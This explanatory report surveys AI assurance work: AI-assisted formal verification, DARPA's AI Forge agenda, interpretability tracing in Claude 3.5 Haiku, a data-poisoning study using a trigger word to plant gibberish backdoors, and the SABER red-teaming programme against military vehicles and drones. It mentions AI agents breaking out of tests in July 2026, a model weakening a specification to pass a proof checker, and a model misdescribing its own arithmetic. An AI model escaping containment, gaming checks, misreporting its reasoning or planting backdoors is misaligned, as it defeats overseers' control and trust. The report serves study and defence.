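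Narrow guarantees could also have helped in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of their tests. "No route leads from these machines to the internet" is a precise specification, and software can check a network's settings against it. Such a check could have found the connection left open in Anthropic's tests. Verifying the barrier around OpenAI's agents would have been harder, but it would have removed flaws like the ones they used from the verified parts, and the agents would have had to find a way around those parts. *The Singapore Consensus* includes containment measures and AI-written code among the things formal verification could cover.

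People may read too much into narrow guarantees. A bank that buys a "verified" firewall may spend less on training its staff, and a thief can then get a password by asking an employee for it. Sellers should therefore have to state which property they proved and what they assumed.

### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification is rare more because of its cost than because of philosophical objections. At $200,000 per person-year, the 20 person-years for seL4's proof would cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. At that rate, a million-line program would cost $460 million to verify, and larger systems have tended to be harder to verify per line.

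By 2026 AI could do much of this work. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), researchers used Claude to explore the structure of their proofs and to help write the code, the specification and the tests. Separate checking programs rejected any code that failed to meet the specification, so the researchers did not have to trust Claude's work. Claude also helped write an unverified driver for a network card. The researchers ran the driver on seL4, which confines it to its own compartment, so seL4's 2009 proof protects the new system from some mistakes in unverified code.

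The saving depends on how much of the work remains for people. Let *h* be the share of the original cost that goes on deciding what to prove and checking the assumptions, and suppose AI makes everything else *k* times cheaper. The new cost, as a share of the old, is

*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*

If people must still do 10% of the verification work (*h*) and AI reduces the effort for the rest by a factor of 100 (*k*), the total effort falls to about 11% of the original. More than 90% of what remains is human work on specifications and assumptions, so improving the AI further would save very little. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification.

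Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to fool than a set of tests, because a proof must hold in every case. This is true as long as the system cannot change the specification. A model that can edit a difficult statement may find it easier to weaken the statement than to prove it, and the checker would accept a proof of the weaker version.

AI could help even more with maintenance. Engineers may have to repair a proof whenever they change the code, which makes verified software expensive to update. The need for verification is also growing, because AI helps attackers find flaws and produces more code than people can review. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

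Making proofs easier to produce will help less with the models themselves. If some input makes a model behave dangerously, the claim that it never does so is false and cannot be proved.

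## AI Forge: a research agenda for AI in national security

On 1 June 2026 DARPA, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI launched the next phase of AI Forge, which will pay universities to study why AI models fail and how an enemy could make them fail. The research is intended for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Unlike AIQ and CLARA, AI Forge does not depend on mathematical guarantees, though a few of its research problems call for them.

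### Who chose the problems

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DARPA to set up the programme with the other two agencies and named its three subjects: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour, in part by examining its internal workings. Control means keeping a system's behaviour within what its operators intend.

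DARPA worked out the details after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies, the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The resulting agenda, *AI Forge*, sets out 15 problems, five for each subject. It does not mention any universities attending the workshop, although universities will do the research.

The companies therefore helped to choose research that the government will pay for. DARPA presents this to them as a chance to use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". The public should benefit too, because DARPA wants teams to release their work under open-source licences, which could let a hospital or a small developer use it. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, calls the programme a crucial step towards getting safety research into government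 and military systems.

### Small awards and short projects

Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first request for information. That request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes projects lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Teams also get access to frontier models and cloud computing, which they budget for separately.

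Each university could submit one proposal of up to five pages, on one problem. A governing council chooses which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and which of those to fund. The non-profit Riverside Research handles the contracts. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, which matters because more than half of US doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas.

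The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints a Defense Department statement that puts AI Forge at $40 million. The statement does not say how many years this covers or which agency will pay. That amount would fund 26 projects at $1.5 million each if none of it went to computing or administration.

The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the programme's website listed no active projects. DARPA does not seem to have announced any awards by early December, but it has already revised the agenda. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems for the second round, including a new group on assurance and a problem about controlling AI systems that do research on their own.

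Some of the goals are a poor fit for 12-month projects. DARPA wants groups of AI agents that an adversary cannot possibly manipulate into causing a catastrophe. Proving the small seL4 microkernel correct took about 20 person-years. A university team can test an idea in 12 months, but it is unlikely to finish anything on that scale.

### Do companies neglect this research?

DARPA argues for public money because these problems offer companies no quick profit and are therefore "underfunded and under-explored". It gives no spending figures to support this.

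The claim looks weak for interpretability in general. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for examining its Gemma 2 models. Building them took more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3. In April 2025 the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million for interpretability work from investors including Anthropic, which is more than the reported budget of AI Forge.

Companies also have commercial reasons to work on control and robustness. A customer will not give an AI agent access to its email if a stranger's message can take over the agent. After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to improve how they monitored their own agents.

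Still, the research that companies publish on safety does not show that they fund it adequately. They do not report what they spend on it, and their promises can be unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control much more capable AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

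DARPA's case is stronger for specifically military problems. Few commercial customers need an agent that handles secret and unclassified files without mixing them, or a vehicle that keeps learning from sensor data while an enemy tries to corrupt it, so a company would have to do expensive work for a few government buyers.

A better argument for public money than DARPA's is that companies may spend too little even on profitable research, because a company that publishes a good method for finding faults in models helps its rivals as much as itself. This argument applies to the whole agenda, but $40 million will not change much by itself, since Amazon's infrastructure commitment for 2026 is 5,500 times as large.

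### Finding the cause of a decision

Many interpretability methods show only that some part of a model was active when it made a decision. DARPA wants to know which part caused the decision, so that an operator can predict when the model will fail.

Suppose a simple tank detector has two internal signals, *t* for caterpillar tracks and *m* for mud. It calculates a score, 3*t* + 0.1*m*, and reports a tank if the score is above 2. In the training photos almost every tank stands in mud, so when there is a tank, both signals are usually 1 and the score is 3.1. Someone who only watches the signals would find that mud predicts the detector's output about as well as tracks do.

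An experimenter can separate the two by changing one signal at a time. Setting *m* to 0 lowers the score to 3.0, and the detector still reports a tank. Setting *t* to 0 lowers the score to 0.1, and the detector no longer reports one. The operator now knows that the detector should recognise a tank on a dry road but will miss one whose tracks are covered.

Real models have far too many signals for anyone to test them all like this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a shortcut to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows enough to answer a question:

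1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. It used 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as a familiar name.
2. For a given question, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer.
3. They returned to the original model, turned some of those features up or down and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

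The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it did not know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had invented. The tracing suggested that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. When the researchers turned those features up for the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

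The same fault can occur without interference. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It had probably learned to recognise his name but not which papers he wrote. An intelligence analyst could therefore expect the model to invent more facts about a slightly famous general than about one absent from its training data, which is close to the kind of prediction DARPA wants.

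The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The readable network is also only an imitation of the original, and may reach the same answer in a different way. The third step guards against this, but turning a feature up far beyond its normal range can produce behaviour that never occurs in use.

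Time is another limit. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the model's calculations on a prompt of a few dozen words. OpenAI's agents left more than 17,000 logged events at Hugging Face. At two hours per event, an investigator would need about 17 years of full-time work to go through them.

DARPA therefore also wants to automate explanations, but it warns that an automatic explainer might produce fluent stories that are untrue. Lindsey and colleagues found a small example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

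An army that rents a model may have no access to its internal workings. For such cases, DARPA wants methods that can find the cause of a failure without that access, even when the mistake happened many steps earlier. Anthropic did something similar when it edited the records of Mythos 5's break-in and replayed them to see what changed the model's behaviour.

### Poisoned training data

Some faults come from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. This often creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

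Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, published evidence that an attacker does not need to control a certain share of that text to poison a model. This weakens the natural assumption that larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

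Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

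They measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave each token a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 20. A successful attack makes perplexity jump after the trigger and leaves it normal otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack was unreliable, but 250 were enough at every size.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
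| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

If the attacker had needed the same share of the data for both models, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents. One person with a simple program could write 250 web pages in an afternoon.

The 250 documents in the study taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice, so the result does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model dangerous. Teaching a model to slip security holes into its code might take many more. In separate tests, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of existing models so that a trigger made them obey harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which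 is much smaller and better guarded than pretraining data.

The study also doesn't show that the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters. The largest Llama 3 model is about 31 times that size. Additional training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and commercial models get a lot of further training before release. The researchers also put the documents into the data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past developers' filters for low-quality text, and pages of random tokens would be easy to filter out.

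DARPA warns that a small, constant number of files, designed to be statistically undetectable, can plant a backdoor. The study supports the constant number, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but its poisoned files were not hard to detect, so DARPA's warning goes further than this evidence. Still, nobody can check every page of an internet-sized dataset for poisoned files, so DARPA sensibly asks for training methods that limit the harm from any that get through.

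One existing method can guarantee that an answer will withstand a specific number of planted documents. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each group and has the models vote. A planted document can corrupt only the model whose group contains it. If 40 of 51 models vote for one answer and 11 for another, an attacker must change at least 15 votes to reverse the result, so no 14 planted documents can do it. Protection against 250 documents would take at least 501 models, even if all of them agreed. Each would learn from only a tiny part of the data, which may be acceptable for a simple image classifier but would severely weaken a frontier model.

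### Records of what went into a model

When someone discovers poisoned or faulty data, the owner of a model needs to know whether the model was trained on it. A provenance record lists what went into a system and what has changed since the last version. DARPA wants such records to cover everything from training to deployment and to show which parts people wrote and which other AI systems produced.

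Suppose an air force uses a model to sort maintenance reports. Its supplier started from an open-weight model and trained it further on 40,000 old reports and 10,000 written by an AI agent. The record of how the model was made would hold digital fingerprints of the original weights, both sets of reports and the training program, along with the supplier's digital signature. If somebody later found that the agent had confused two engine parts, the air force could search its records for every model trained on those 10,000 reports.

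The record should also show how an update changed the model's behaviour. Engineers can give the old and new versions the same questions and list every answer that differs. If the supplier has made its training exactly repeatable, as ByteDance did to find faulty chips, an inspector could rerun a short stretch of it to check that the record is accurate.

Provenance records would not have prevented the attack in the October 2025 study, because a document poisoned from the start has a valid fingerprint. The signatures also have to stay secure for as long as the record is kept. After the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, starting a new archive with the older signature methods would be unwise.

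The agenda also covers ways to contain AI agents, monitor them and correct their behaviour while they work.

### SABER: attacking military AI to test it

DARPA was already testing the robustness of military AI in another way. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) introduces Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a 24-month programme to build a "red team" that attacks the military's own AI systems. Researchers had fooled many such systems, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA said the military had no well-developed way to test whether the same attacks would work on equipment already in the field.

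The red team attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones in exercises that last at least a week. It can put a printed pattern in front of a camera, interfere with signals, hack into the system or corrupt its training data. Some research teams invent the attacks, another combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries them out. The organisers vary what the attackers have to work with, from full access to the model to almost no knowledge of it. This should show how much the laboratory results exaggerate the danger.

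Attackers must also fool several sensors at once. If a printed pattern fools the camera on 40% of passes and another trick fools the laser scanner on 25%, the two sensors will both fail on only 10% of passes, assuming the failures are independent. An attacker could do better by using poisoned data to corrupt the software that combines the sensors' readings, which would be a common-cause failure.

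DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and other generative AI from the program. SABER concentrates on discriminative models, which sort inputs into categories such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle". DARPA does not explain the choice at length, but it tells bidders to assume that a drone carries a small model of this kind, so the restriction follows from the equipment under test. The restriction made sense in early 2025, but a drone that passed every SABER test could still receive bad orders from headquarters staff who rely on a language model. AI Forge covers language models, although its university teams will not attack real weapons in the field.

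SABER also leaves out defence. The red team tells the vehicles' operators what it found, but the programme does not pay for repairs. Its methods could also serve as weapons, since DARPA accepts proposals for attacking an enemy's AI-controlled drones. This helps to explain why participants in the exercises need a security clearance and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. As a result, a company that makes delivery drones with similar cameras may never learn which attacks worked.
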